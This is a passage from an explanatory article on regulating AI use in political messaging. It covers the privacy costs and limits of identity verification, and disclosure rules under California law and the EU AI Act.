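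The first check poses the greatest risk to privacy because somebody has to handle the information it collects, which may include an identity document or a scan of the face or eyes. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification. They also warn that rules requiring real identities endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who may have the best reasons to discuss politics anonymously. They favour letting verified people post without their names and checking them again from time to time.

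Even a perfect scheme would prove only that a person had obtained the credential. That person could sell it, lose it to a hacker, or let a model write every post. The scheme would be more effective against one operator with thousands of accounts than against thousands of paid people with one account each.

### Disclosure laws

Other rules require whoever uses the AI to disclose it. Prior reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first text message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Since 2019, California law has also banned using an undisclosed bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote.

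The EU's AI Act, whose transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. It also requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Josh Justice, who runs a political texting company, told Prior that a disclaimer makes AI texts more acceptable but defeats the purpose of texting, which was to put voters in touch with people. The label may hurt campaigns less than he fears. It made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, though almost all the participants recognised the chatbot anyway.

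Disclosure laws work best on campaigns and companies that a regulator can identify and fine. Like defamation law, they do little against hidden operators. In Georgia, for example, Cyabra could not determine which country the accounts came from.
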